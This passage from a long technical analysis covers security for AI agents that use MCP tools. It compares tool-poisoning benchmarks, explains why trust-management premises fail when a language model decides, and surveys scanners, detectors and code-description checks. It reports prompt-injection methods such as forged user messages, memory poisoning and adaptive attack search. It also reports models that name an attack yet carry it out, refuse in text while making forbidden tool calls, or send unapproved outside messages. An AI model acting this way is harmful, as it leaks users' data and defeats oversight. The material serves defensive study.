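For a company that wants to rely on a low score, the most important limitation is that a fixed set of scenarios doesn't test wording that an attacker has adapted to a particular model. When Shi and colleagues used an automatic method to refine their poisoned descriptions, the success rate against an undefended GPT-4o-mini rose from 10.31% to 15.45%.

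Four of the 45 scenarios also tested less than their names suggest, because they only mentioned features such as streaming or change notifications in a description without using them. The highest rate for any type of attack, 51.9% for parameter binding, comes from 208 tests. That is about as many as a single scenario produces, so the wording of that scenario may explain much of the result.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

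MCPTox has a higher average attack success rate, 36.5% across 20 model settings, with a maximum of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Wang and colleagues built its 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 real servers. MCP Security Bench averages 40.35% across 2,000 cases and ten models. The three teams counted different things, so these figures don't show that agents had become safer by 2026.

Wang and colleagues recorded the call the model proposed without executing it. They counted a success only if the model chose a legitimate tool for the harmful action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because they considered it less stealthy, and such calls made up 18.9% of all failures. Shaikh and Montaruli counted many such calls as successes, so the same behaviour could raise the success rate in one study and lower it in the other.

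Zhang and colleagues actually ran the tools in their tests, then examined the agent's workspace to see whether, for example, a file had changed. Shaikh and Montaruli's criticism that earlier benchmarks measured only whether the model went along with an instruction therefore doesn't apply to this study. But the study's average success rate covers twelve types of attack, many of which rely on tool results or extra arguments. Injected descriptions alone succeeded in 20.21% of cases.

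A comparison of the same models shows how much the method matters. These are attack success rates for poisoned descriptions only, except that Shaikh and Montaruli's figure covers all their scenarios:

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | 10.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – | – |
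| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | – | 3.6% |

The wording of the attacks probably explains part of the gap for GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues' example adds a command to the end of a description, without the condition and the reason that made the MCPTox descriptions effective. The two tests of DeepSeek-R1 were about a year apart and may have used different releases of the model and different scoring.

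A company can use these studies to compare models within one benchmark, but the percentages are not the probability that its own agent will be harmed. Every test included an attack, whereas most of the converters in a registry may be harmless. On the other hand, an attacker who finds a description that works against a popular model can use it on every agent built on that model.

### What annotations can tell a host

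Hosts could rely less on free text if providers described their tools in standard fields. MCP's annotations, which arrived in the revision of March 2025, are an attempt at this. The Model Context Protocol maintainers chose cautious defaults for all four hints:

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a host might do if the provider states the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads | No | Skip the confirmation prompt |
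| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something | Yes | Leave out a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | No | Retry automatically after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | Yes | Check its output less closely |

Each client has to decide how much weight to give a hint from an untrusted server. By default, a host assumes the worst about a tool without annotations, so a hint can only confirm that assumption or weaken it. A careful host gains almost nothing when an unknown provider confirms the assumption, and it shouldn't trust the provider's claim that a tool is safer. It therefore loses very little by following Hosmer's advice to ignore these hints.

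*Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its official C# software kit, takes nearly the same position, stating that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults for missing annotations, and many servers provide no annotations. A host that prompted the user before every call to an unannotated tool would interrupt people often, which gives its developers a reason to apply the defaults less strictly.

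The maintainers make an exception for the `title`, which they consider useful even from an untrusted server because the worst outcome is a bad display name. This seems to underestimate the risk if the host shows the title when it asks for approval. The user in the Cursor experiment had little more than a name to judge by, and a server could title its converter "Your accountant's invoice tool".

Hints are more useful when the company has another reason to trust the server. For example, a company that runs its own server for currency rates might let the agent call tools marked read-only without an approval prompt. Even this use was limited in March 2026, when the maintainers reported that no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

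Several groups want to add more annotations, and engineers from GitHub and OpenAI have drafted some that would describe how sensitive a tool's data is and how far to trust it. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol project set up an interest group to review the proposals. The project's *Tool Annotations Charter* leaves open whether results should have annotations too, and whether a tool's annotations should be able to change between calls. More detailed labels would help hosts deal with honest providers, but a dishonest provider could fill in the new fields falsely, just as it can with the existing ones.

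For this reason, the maintainers ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and is useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract is an enforced guarantee. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from the authorisation system, the connection or the environment the tool runs in.

The converter's provider might set `openWorldHint` to false to indicate that the tool contacts nobody else. If the converter runs on the company's own machine, the company can make this true by blocking its network access, whatever the provider intended. If it runs on the provider's machine, the company can only control what the host sends.

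## Which assumptions fail when a language model decides

The company could ask the agent's own model to judge the invoice converter instead of leaving that to a compliance checker. The model would read the description, the certificates and the bookkeeper's request, and then decide. But the guarantees of trust management and trust negotiation depend on seven premises about the decision-maker:

1. Examining evidence cannot change the examiner.
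2. More evidence never undoes a satisfied policy.
3. The same inputs give the same decision.
4. Judging one stranger leaves dealings with others unaffected.
5. The discloser knows what it discloses.
6. Terms have agreed meanings.
7. The decider's goal is fixed before the encounter.

The early researchers made the second premise a formal condition and proposed ways to ensure the sixth. They could mostly take the other five for granted because correctly written ordinary software satisfies them, but a language model can violate all seven.

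### 1. Examining evidence cannot change the examiner

PolicyMaker ran credentials that were programs, but its own rules stayed the same whatever a credential contained. A language model doesn't keep its rules separate from the text it is judging, because it generates each word from all the text before it. The converter's description therefore affects how the model judges that description.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email assistant whose user had not asked it to send anything. One email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly flagged this as an attack. The attacker then moved the claim into a forged earlier message from the user, quoted further down in the email. This time the model reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission, and it sent the reply.

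Ordinary software can make this assumption hold again by keeping the provider's text away from the component that makes the decision, as a compliance checker does when it reads only signed credentials. Filtering the text before a model reads it is less effective. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner rejected 20 of their 45 poisoning scenarios.

### 2. More evidence never undoes a satisfied policy

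If a policy is monotonic, the checker can stop as soon as it finds a proof, because further information can't reverse an approval. A language model may approve a request and then refuse the same request after reading more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one sender's requests within a certain scope, and the sender then asked for something outside it. With no earlier messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out the out-of-scope request in 30–36% of cases. After one to ten in-scope requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two.

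The extra evidence improved these decisions, and the models still carried out proper requests. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early messages could also widen what the agent considers permitted. In a trust negotiation, a credential that the model had agreed to show could become locked again halfway through, so the proof that compatible strategies always succeed would no longer apply.

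The host can restore monotonicity by recording which conditions a converter has met and letting a checker apply the policy. The drawback is that the model can no longer reconsider, except where the policy requires fresh confirmation.

### 3. The same inputs give the same decision

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. They paused each run when the agent first read the planted instruction, then let it continue from that point several times. When the model acted without first writing out its reasoning, two continuations had the same outcome in 90–99% of cases for most models. With reasoning switched on, they had the same outcome in 65–94% of cases.

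The models were small or are now outdated. Reasoning did not consistently make them safer. It lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On three of the four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 to 11 runs for a majority vote to have a 90% chance of matching its more likely decision.

A model's behavior can change from one start of the program that runs it to another. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, found that one Qwen model sent data to an attacker in all 60 runs after one start and in none of five runs after another. The model, prompts and software version were the same, and Leong could not identify the cause.

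A model that refuses a converter today may approve it on a later request. The host can prevent this by storing the first decision with a fingerprint of the tool definition and reusing that decision whenever the fingerprint matches. However, the host would then also repeat a wrong approval.

### 4. Judging one stranger leaves dealings with others unaffected

Shadowing already breaks this premise within a conversation, since one tool's description can change how the agent uses another. If the agent keeps memory between conversations, the effect can continue after the conversation ends.

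Leong tested this by planting a false compliance rule among a company's documents. In the first session, the agent looked up compliance rules and saved them to memory. After two unrelated sessions, a user asked the agent to draft a status email. Of 29 hosted models, seven emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Similarly, an instruction that the agent saved while evaluating the converter could redirect a payment notice weeks after the company rejected the converter.

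The host can evaluate each candidate in a separate conversation and delete everything afterwards, but it has to find every copy. When Leong removed the tool that read saved memories, the attack stopped working on eight of nine models. In another test, three other models retrieved the planted document again and rebuilt the instruction from it, with success rates between 32.5% and 97.5%.

### 5. The discloser knows what it discloses

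Trust negotiation software either sends a certificate or doesn't, but a language model writes a tool's arguments as text and can copy or paraphrase anything in its context into them. The model may also treat permission to do one thing as permission to do another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the second problem with 100 email threads. In each thread, a colleague asked the agent to take an internal action that it was allowed to take and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved, such as telling a recruiter what somebody earned. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval reduced GPT-5.2's rate to 12% and the other two models' rates to zero.

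The host can inspect every argument before sending it, so it can block a known bank account number, but it can't reliably detect a paraphrased email. For the converter, the host could fill in the invoice and tax number from the company's records and give the model no free text field, so that the assumption would hold again for that call.

### 6. Terms have agreed meanings

Winsborough and colleagues wrote their policies as logical expressions, each satisfied by a definite set of credential combinations. A language model instead interprets words from their context, and a stranger may have written part of it.

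*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model that had to classify a text as positive or negative. The attacker's text redefined the main task as detecting spam and described tone as a clue to whether something was spam. The text passed a detector trained to notice changes of task, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. A converter's description could similarly define "invoice" to include all correspondence with the supplier, and the model might then send those emails as part of an approved disclosure.

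Software can enforce a definition the company has written down, such as a list of fields that make up an invoice, but it can't determine what the bookkeeper meant by "sort out this invoice".

### 7. The decider's goal is fixed before the encounter

In a trust negotiation, each side sets its requirements before the exchange. A language model instead receives the user's goal as text, alongside text from strangers, and has to infer which steps serve that goal. An attacker can add a step without changing the goal. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, the attacker's text described inviting an outsider to the company's workspace as a one-time check needed before the user's request. The defence in that test repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. This didn't help, because the attack had not turned the model away from that request.

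An attacker can also argue that an action serves the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with emails claiming, for example, that an important client was waiting. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but they treat this figure as illustrative because some of the emails also falsely claimed that the user had agreed, which the test's rules prohibited. The attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

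The host can store the original request where no tool can alter it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) takes the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent and judges every state-changing action against it. This keeps the wording of the goal fixed, but someone still has to decide in advance which actions a request permits.

### Models that name an attack and still carry it out

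A model may fail to protect a company even from attacks it recognises. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 named the attack in four of its ten failures but still made the harmful call.

Leong studied this with an agent that reviewed software changes. Each change came with a comment containing requests to alter a web address, leak passwords and contact an outside server, all of which the agent's instructions prohibited. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model both used cautionary wording and carried out at least part of the attack.

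| How the comment presented its request | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated security scan | 100 | 29 | 36 |
| Order from the security team | 68 | 0 | 58 |
| Ordinary review feedback | 71 | 92 | 2 |

These figures are upper limits. Leong detected caution by searching for phrases such as "should not", which don't prove that the model understood the attack, and 43% of the cases involved only reading the password file. If runs that only read the file don't count as carrying out the attack, the attack rate is still 65% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 and 5% for GPT-5.1.

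Other researchers have seen the same behaviour in different settings. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), five of eighteen models ran malware after recognising in their reasoning that the request was malicious. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes agents in environments where a planted file had replaced a genuine software module. In ten trials, an agent ran the planted code despite understanding the trick. In three of these, it first ran the code while deliberately testing its suspicion. An agent that investigates a suspicious converter by calling it could do the same kind of harm.

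Models also refuse users' harmful requests in text while carrying them out through tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases in which its text refused. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that in four of five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model chose an action than when it wrote a reply. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal explains only part of the problem.

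A model generates both its warnings and its tool calls, and nothing guarantees that the calls will agree with the warnings. Jia and colleagues found that in most runs where the agent obeyed a planted instruction, it had discussed that instruction early in its reasoning. It had also done so in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. In one run, the agent didn't mention passwords in the first half of its reasoning, yet it later changed one as the attacker had asked. *Bad Memory* (2026) adds that a model's explanation for refusing may be a justification produced afterwards.

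The host could block further calls whenever the model reports an attack. That might have prevented four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, but not the six in which the model gave no warning.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, who the information is about, its type and the conditions under which it is shared, any of which an attacker can lie about.

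Suppose an email states that the finance director has approved a supplier's new bank account. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent decides from an observation *o*, which consists of facts it has verified and claims it hasn't.
2. There are two possible situations with the same *o*. In one, the director approved the change. In the other, an attacker invented the approval.
3. The agent's policy can depend only on *o*, so it makes the change with the same probability *p* in both situations.
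4. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate change with probability 1 − *p*.

```
P(act | attack) + P(block | legitimate)  =  p + (1 − p)  =  1
```

At least one of these errors has a probability of one half or more. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same observation makes one of them every time.

The mathematics is correct, so any objection must be to the steps. The second is the easiest to challenge, because verification can separate the two situations. If the director signs approvals with a private key, the forged claim no longer looks like the genuine one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say their theorem doesn't prove that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because each verification method covers only some claims and attackers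 can keep inventing others. That prediction is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The third step applies to any decision-maker, including a person or a compliance checker. The checker sets *p* to zero for everything unproved, so it never accepts the forged approval, but it also blocks the genuine one if nobody signed it. The argument therefore shows only that a model can't act on unproved claims without some risk of being deceived, not that a model is worse than a checker.

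In the fourth step, one error may do much more harm than the other. The company can retry a blocked change tomorrow, but may never recover a payment to a thief. The agent could also ask the bookkeeper instead of acting or blocking, an option the paper also mentions, but this helps only if the bookkeeper can check the claim.

### Training models to rank instructions

The latest measurements are a serious objection to this pessimism. In July 2026, the three newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study fell for fewer than 2% of the attacks. If training can make a model ignore hostile text this consistently, examining evidence might not change how the model judges in practice, even though it still reads everything as one sequence.

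In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above text from tools. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides training data for this, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the hierarchy to more levels. These methods rely on the model itself to apply the ranking. Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) argues for enforcing it outside the model instead.

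Tool definitions fit this approach poorly. They are often in the system prompt, so a stranger's text can appear at the highest level. The agent can't just ignore them, because it needs the provider's instructions to use the tool. The ranking also depends on attributing each statement to the right source, and the forged message in the email example worked because the model attributed it to the user.

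Training against familiar attacks can make a model worse at judging unfamiliar ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with Meta SecAlign, a version trained to resist planted instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed that a reply was permitted, the original model sent one in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. Both models resisted all 4,300 older attacks they were tested on, but when instructed to flag suspicious content, SecAlign reported 54.6% of those attacks to the user and the original reported 89.8%.

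### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues did this to twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. One of their methods uses a language model to propose many versions of an attack, scores the target's responses, and refines the versions that come closest to working.

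Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rate against SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues used older models, and their attackers had large computing budgets and often had detailed feedback. A converter's provider could get some of that feedback by privately testing tool descriptions on the same commercial agent.

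Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested newer models. Their original emails made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of cases. When an attacking model could revise each email up to fifteen times, in three separate attempts, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The final emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The test favoured the attacker somewhat, because the assistant's instructions told it not to ask the user before sending an email it considered appropriate.

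Neither study tested the three Claude models that did best in July. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports more favourable results from a large public competition. Three common strategies, including impersonating the user, each succeeded in only 3.4% of attempts. But participants impersonated the user in over 100,000 attempts, so that strategy still succeeded thousands of times.

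A low score can also have causes other than resistance. The newest models' training data may have included the published techniques behind Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios. Seven of the attack types were new, but the study reports success by type only for all eighteen models combined, so we can't tell whether the best models resisted the new types as well as the others. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may avoid an attack without recognising it, because the planted instruction has nothing to do with its current task. An attacker could then succeed by making the instruction fit the task better.

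Leong's memory experiment shows how much an attack's success can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in any of the 40 runs where the user asked for a draft, but the attack succeeded in all 20 runs where the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it.

On this evidence, training has made the best models much safer against familiar attacks, probably including most that careless attackers would copy. The premise still fails against somebody who targets the company's agent. If each new wording of an attack had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried a hundred wordings would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

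### What a model can notice

A compliance checker would approve a properly certified converter that requested the company's bank login, unless a rule prohibited such requests. A model can infer that converting an invoice doesn't require a bank login. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar ability when it cited poisoned descriptions in its refusals. In *Bad Memory*, an Opus model usually followed a planted instruction to install an outdated software package, but in one case it identified a known security flaw in that version and used a safe alternative.

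Models seem to notice more attacks when their only task is to judge. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a separate checking step on 80 attacks disguised as routine technical details. When its instructions described the behaviour to look for, the checking step detected all 80 and raised no false alarms on harmless pages. With less specific instructions, it missed about half of the attacks.

The host can use this ability by letting the model reject a converter but not approve one that has failed the company's policy. An attacker who manipulates the model can then stop it from rejecting a converter, but still needs valid credentials. A rival could plant text that makes the model reject a good converter. The company would then lose a useful tool but wouldn't disclose the invoice.

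## Inspecting a tool before its first use

Few tools have credentials in 2026, so a host that finds an unfamiliar invoice converter will often have to examine it. The host can inspect the description, the code and the tool's behaviour in a trial run, and check whether the description matches the code. These checks can reveal different problems, such as a hostile instruction in the description of a tool whose code is faultless, or code that sends invoices to a third party when nothing in the description looks suspicious.

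### Proofs and models from the provider

Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, is a way to run strangers' programs safely. The recipient first defines a safety policy in formal logic, for example that a program must never read memory outside a certain area. The provider sends its program with a mathematical proof that the program obeys the policy. The recipient then checks the proof with a small, fast checker before running the program. It doesn't have to trust the provider, because a faulty proof fails the check.

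The converter's provider would have to produce a new proof whenever it changed the code. The company would also have to state its requirements formally. It could do this for "opens no network connection", but for correct conversion it would have to formally define the right ledger entry for every kind of invoice.

Model-carrying code, which Sekar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2001) proposed in *Model-carrying code (MCC)*, requires less of the provider. Instead of a proof, the provider supplies a short model of the program's security-relevant behaviour. The converter's model might state that it reads one invoice file, writes one result file and contacts nobody. The host uses the model in three steps:

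1. It automatically compares the model with the company's policy.
2. If the two conflict, the company can refuse the program or revise the policy in view of what the program is for.
3. While the program runs, the host monitors it and can stop anything the model doesn't include.

Because of the third step, a provider gains little from supplying a false model. In *Model-Carrying Code*, Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues add that the model links a high-level policy to the machine code the recipient gets. They expected their method to suit most existing programs, which were in C or C++, whereas proof-carrying code worked only with more restrictive languages. MCP's annotations are a very small model of this kind, but without the enforcement.

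Both methods require the company to run the program itself. Otherwise a provider could send a valid proof about one converter and run a different one on its own server.

### Searching descriptions for suspicious patterns

Most inspection starts with the tool's description, because a tool definition includes neither a proof nor an enforceable model. The simplest scanners search the description for patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that a framework could run when it first receives a server's list of tools. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

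| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the hostile text arrived after the tool's description, for example in a tool's result. In others, it didn't match the scanner's patterns because it resembled a statement of policy or was in another language. The number of missed scenarios is a poor measure of the harm the scanner would prevent, because some of the missed descriptions were in Chinese or German, a type that had often succeeded in the main study, while others used invisible characters, which had never worked.

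Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server, such as one advising the model to use `read_text_file` instead. Such advice is useful but has the same form as an attack that redirects an agent to a different tool. The scanner in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reduces false alarms with exceptions. For instance, it ignores a description that warns the model never to treat certain text as an instruction. The exceptions make its alarms more reliable, but the scanner still can't interpret the meaning of a sentence.

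Scanners also differ in what they look for. *MCP-38* (2026) used a list of 38 threats to compare five products that scan tools or filter their traffic, and none of the products covered more than four. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRUSTDESC* that a provider can also word a misleading description so that automated filters don't flag it.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers can also train a detector on examples instead of writing patterns by hand. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) combined poisoned descriptions from the MCPTox benchmark with harmless ones from the public code of established developers. They reserved 142 descriptions for testing, 48 of them poisoned. Pattern rules from Cisco's MCP scanner caught 10 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 94 harmless descriptions, while three trained detectors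 classified all 142 correctly.

One of the three was a fairly simple statistical classifier that works from word frequencies, so the task can't have been very hard. Every poisoned description came from the same benchmark, so those in the test probably resembled those in training. The detector built on BERT, an older language model, associated words such as "must" and "should" with attacks, although honest providers also use them. Mattsson and colleagues expect their detectors to perform poorly on attacks that differ substantially from the training data. The detectors work only in English and don't examine code.

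The researchers built a program that runs a detector when the agent is about to call a tool. This is too late to stop shadowing, which every attack in their training data uses, because the program would check the legitimate tool and let the call through. A host should instead run the detector before any tool description reaches the model.

A harder test for a detector is recognising kinds of attack it has never seen. *ShieldNet* (2026) trained a detector on about 6,000 samples of tools' network activity, leaving out three attack techniques and 17 categories of server. The detector still recognised attacks from the omitted groups, and it outperformed three scanners that inspect tools without running them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) likewise found that Cisco's scanner could not replace a trained detector in sessions with tampered servers, even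 with all ten of its rule sets switched on. However, a company can monitor network activity only for tools on its own machines, and ShieldNet also has to decrypt the traffic.

### Guardrails and agents that undo their actions

A host can also leave a description in the model's context and add a guardrail, a filter meant to catch harmful content as the agent works. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When the Manual Lies* with MCP-TDP, a benchmark of 32 cases of poisoned descriptions. They ran each case five times on each of eight models and judged whether the attack succeeded by inspecting the files and logs it left in an isolated environment.

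Liu and colleagues tested filters against poisoned tool descriptions by adding them to two models. The filters were based on LlamaGuard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They explain that such filters are designed to detect openly malicious requests, whereas a poisoned description presents the harmful action as something the tool needs to work. They suggest that the filter's instructions may have interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse.

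That suggestion rests on very little evidence. If the filtered test had as many runs as the original, 160 per model, the increase for Gemini is about three runs and could be due to chance. The evidence that filtering didn't help is much clearer, though both models are now outdated.

In the agents' logs, the researchers also noticed what they call reactive self-correction, mainly in DeepSeek and Claude models. The agent carried out a poisoned instruction, saw that the result conflicted with the user's request, and tried to reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted file. The paper presents this as a promising second line of defence but doesn't report how often agents attempted it or succeeded. It would also be of limited use to the bookkeeper, because an agent might correct a ledger entry but can't retrieve an invoice it has already sent.

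### Comparing the description with the code

A description can pass all these checks and still be false. To find out, somebody has to compare it with the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a tool as inconsistent if

```
F_claimed ≠ F_actual   or   E_actual ⊈ E_claimed
```

Here *F* is what the tool does and *E* is the set of its effects, such as changing a file or sending data elsewhere. Under the second condition, a tool may have fewer effects than its description discloses, but not more.

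Researchers found a tool that was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A company that used such a converter for its invoices would disclose every one to a party it had never considered. Another tool was described as requiring the user's approval for each order on a trading exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately.

DCIChecker, a program, collects the code that a tool can reach and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare it with the tool's description. It examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and reported a mismatch in 1,907, or 9.93%. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool, though 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases. The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. About a quarter of the cases involved effects that the description didn't mention.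 The count includes honest mistakes, such as a description that nobody updated when the code changed.

The model's verdict depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. They measured this on 400 tools that people had checked by hand:

| Question to the model | Reported mismatches that were real | Real mismatches found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the description consistent with the code? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
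| Is the description inconsistent with the code? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a third query when the answers differed | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The last figure is probably too high for ordinary use. DCIChecker had reported a mismatch in half of the 400 tools, but it reported one in only about 11% of all tools with descriptions. Five of the 200 tools it had passed were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full collection and found roughly 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

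Ordinary scanners did much worse on the 197 confirmed mismatches, partly because they were built for other purposes. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, flagged 50, and the Python code scanner Bandit flagged 34.

A host can also discard the provider's description and write its own. Ye and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes a new description from the tool's code. The system first removes the programmer's comments and shortens long names, since a provider could use either to influence the model. It then runs the tool to test whichever of the description's statements it can. For a spreadsheet tool, the model's first draft wrongly stated that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. In a trial, the tool produced an error instead, and the system corrected the description.

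Writing a description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds. In tests with 52 tools, the new descriptions raised agents' average task success rate by 4.3%. This approach also keeps the provider's instructions away from the agent's model, but it does not deal with malicious code, which Ye and colleagues assume existing scanners will catch. That assumption may not hold, because the code scanners tested in *MalTool* (2026) missed many malicious tools and flagged some harmless ones. VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, missed most of the malicious tools.

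### Who should inspect

Using the agent's own model to inspect a tool is the riskiest option, because that model can read the mailbox and write to the ledger while it judges the hostile text. It may also recognise an attack and still carry it out. In tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, the most vulnerable models showed no sign of recognising the attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, a system that detects poisoned tool descriptions by examining the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text affects the next word. Between 94% and 99% of its alarms were correct. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't have.

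It is safer to have a separate model without tools inspect the new tool. A hostile description might lead that model to a wrong verdict, but couldn't make it send the company's emails. How good the verdict is depends on what the model can examine. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a model-based judge in Cisco's scanner labelled legitimate but powerful tools unsafe because it read their descriptions instead of their code. VIPER-MCP's own method traces data through the code and confirms suspected flaws in test runs. It raised no false alarms on harmless servers, but missed types of flaw that its developers hadn't yet included.

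Inspecting a tool with an ordinary program is the most predictable method, but the program detects only what its programmers anticipated. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a program that analysed code without running it detected both deliberately vulnerable servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it couldn't parse JavaScript properly. The host should therefore distinguish between "found nothing" and "couldn't inspect this".

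These inspectors work best in sequence. A program can reject the obvious cases before any model reads the description. Then a separate model can compare the description with the code. The agent's model would receive only tools that passed both checks, preferably with a description written by the host.

### What a trial run can show

Trial runs exposed all nine vulnerable servers in the same study, whatever language they were written in. Real servers are harder to test because many won't start. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried to run 91 popular code repositories related to MCP and completed a basic scan of 35. Another 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start, and six failed during a call or ran out of time. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that, for the largest collection of runnable servers, AI agents first repaired the programs and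 got 37,288 of 64,611 ready for testing. A repaired program may help researchers, but a company that tests one hasn't tested the version the provider published.

Tan and colleagues placed unique marker values in files, settings and tool arguments, called the tools, and searched the results for the markers. In a more thorough second round, 12 of 33 repositories returned at least one marker. Returning a marker wasn't always a fault, since one tool had only repeated its input in an error message. The researchers also compared each server's declared abilities with its network activity. Fourteen repositories declared abilities that could involve outside contact but showed no sign of it during the test. Four showed signs of outside contact without declaring any ability that could involve it.

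The second group deserves investigation, but a quiet trial establishes little about the first, whose tools might contact outsiders only when given a real login or different arguments. To prevent damage, the scanner also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write or delete data, so it would leave some of the riskiest functions untested.

Trials are more informative when the tester knows what the tool should refuse. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) infers from a tool's description which files it should be able to read. It then tests the tool with a malicious request that goes beyond those files and a harmless one as a control. The control helps distinguish a tool that enforces its limits from one that doesn't work.

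### When the tool runs on the provider's machine

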